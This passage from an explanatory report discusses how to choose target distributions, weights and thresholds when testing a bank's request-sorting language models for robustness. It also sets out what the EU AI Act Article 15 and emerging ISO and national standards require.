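D: k = (0.1375 − 0.10) / 0.7 = 0.054.

For every 10 percent of requests that change group, C's error rate could exceed the acceptable level by up to 3.2 points, and D's by about half a point, so the bank would choose D. But if the bank accepted an error rate of at most 9 percent, C would be the only candidate left, because D's error rate is already 9.55 percent on the present mixture.

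The bank doesn't need to specify how far its requests might change, but it still has to choose τ, the reference, the loss and the distance. The distance is the least obvious choice. Under the distance above, moving from typed messages to standard calls is no smaller a change than moving to dialect calls. A distance between texts can also predict lost performance poorly, as MAUVE did for the WildChat prompts.

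In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods when the developer knows something about the coming shift. In their version of distributionally robust optimisation, the set contains every distribution within a distance r of the reference. A larger r is more likely to include the real target, but it also makes the model more conservative and can raise its loss. They find that this method does better when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size. The bank might be in that position if it knew that more customers would phone but not how many.

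Their experiments concern stock orders and deliveries, so it is uncertain whether the comparison holds for language models. They also point out that there is no principled way to set r or τ without any information about the shift.

### Who chooses the rule

The people with a stake in the choice of target distribution know different things. A developer knows how its model behaves across many customers, but not how many of a particular bank's callers speak a dialect. The bank knows its own mixture of requests and how errors affect its staff. When a fraud report goes to the wrong desk, the customer suffers the harm, so a bank that sets the weights alone may give such cases too little weight. Customers can also name groups that the bank overlooked, though those who answer a survey may not be those the system serves worst. A regulator can require a minimum for every group, but it can't know the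 right mixture for every firm.

It therefore seems sensible for the bank to supply the expected mixture, for customers to help set the groups and costs, and for a regulator to set minimum standards where an error could do serious harm. Developers are well suited to running diagnostic tests because they can act on the results. Whoever chooses the rule should do so before seeing the scores, because a manager who had already seen the table for C and D could find a defensible rule that favours either model.

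### What Article 15 and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the robustness of high-risk AI systems. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act, but a model that only sorts messages probably isn't. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

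*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't require the provider to declare robustness, and it doesn't specify a test distribution. Under this wording, a provider could declare C's 92 percent without mentioning dialect calls, unless another part of the Act required it.

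The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are European standards that providers can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Commission has requested such standards on robustness, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. The first harmonised standard appeared in 2026, but it covers quality management under Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The listing for *AI trustworthiness framework* by DIN, Germany's standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the project for a European standard on robustness. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard that specifies which distributions they should test on.

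The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated a draft of part 3 of its standard 24029, on statistical tests of neural networks, and the text has since reached the final-draft stage. The 2025 draft requires an organisation to define and document the system's intended domain of use. For tests outside that domain, the organisation must name the other domains of interest or state what counts as unusual. For example, the makers of a speech recogniser for the German of Germany can decide whether to test it on Austrian German, on Austrian and Swiss German, or on every other form of the language. The draft also requires organisations to collect representative data regularly once the system is in use, which is close to the expected-mixture rule.

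The draft has the organisation set a threshold before the test so that it can't adjust the rule to the result. In one of the draft's methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. Like other comparisons of drops, this can favour a poor model. If the limit were 5 points, D would fail with 91 on typed messages and 85 on dialect calls, while a model with 65 and 63 would pass.

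AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisor for AI, gives a more specific example in a guide that isn't legally binding. The system in the example detects false reports, and AESIA considers treating a true report as false an especially serious error. To test the system, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and replaces 5 percent of the words in each report with random Spanish words. This is a diagnostic target, since nobody writes reports that way. A random word could also change a report's meaning.

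It also matters that the test has equal numbers of true and false reports. Suppose the system misjudges 12 percent of true reports and 4 percent of false ones, and that 95 percent of the reports it receives in use are true (all invented figures). The error rate would be 8 percent on the test but 11.6 percent in use, where most of the errors would be misjudged true reports, the more serious kind.

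Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't settle such choices, and they propose a separate layer of standards for each field. They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against deliberate manipulation of the images. The tuberculosis system was trained on X-rays from a hospital in China and tested on X-rays from the United States. Both tests were reasonable, but neither would have measured what the other did. A standard for medical imaging could require both. Providers might then train for the listed tests, as Roth and colleagues warn. Tamponi and colleagues propose that standards bodies keep an updatable collection of methods, to which providers could suggest additions.

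### What a complete robustness statement must name

Readers can interpret the result only if the bank reports the choices behind it, whatever rule it follows. A complete statement for model D might contain the following.

| Item | Entry for model D (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Sorting each request into one of 77 intents |
| Reference | Typed messages from January to March 2026, 91 percent correct |
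| Target | All typed and spoken requests that the bank expects in early 2027 |
| Source of examples | 1,000 real requests from each of the three groups, with labels from trained staff |
| Weights | 70 percent typed, 25 percent standard calls, 5 percent dialect calls |
| Measure | Percentage of correct intents: 90.45, with a 95 percent interval of about ±1.3 points |
| Date | Test in September 2026, with the model and transcription software in use that month |

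The bank should report the three group scores alongside the total so that readers can apply their own weights. If it wants to call the model robust, it also has to state the lowest score or largest drop it would have accepted.

Leaving out one item can make a large difference. If the bank doesn't state the weights, it could truthfully report C's accuracy as 92.0 percent, by weighting the three groups according to the expected mixture, or as 81.7 percent, by weighting them equally.
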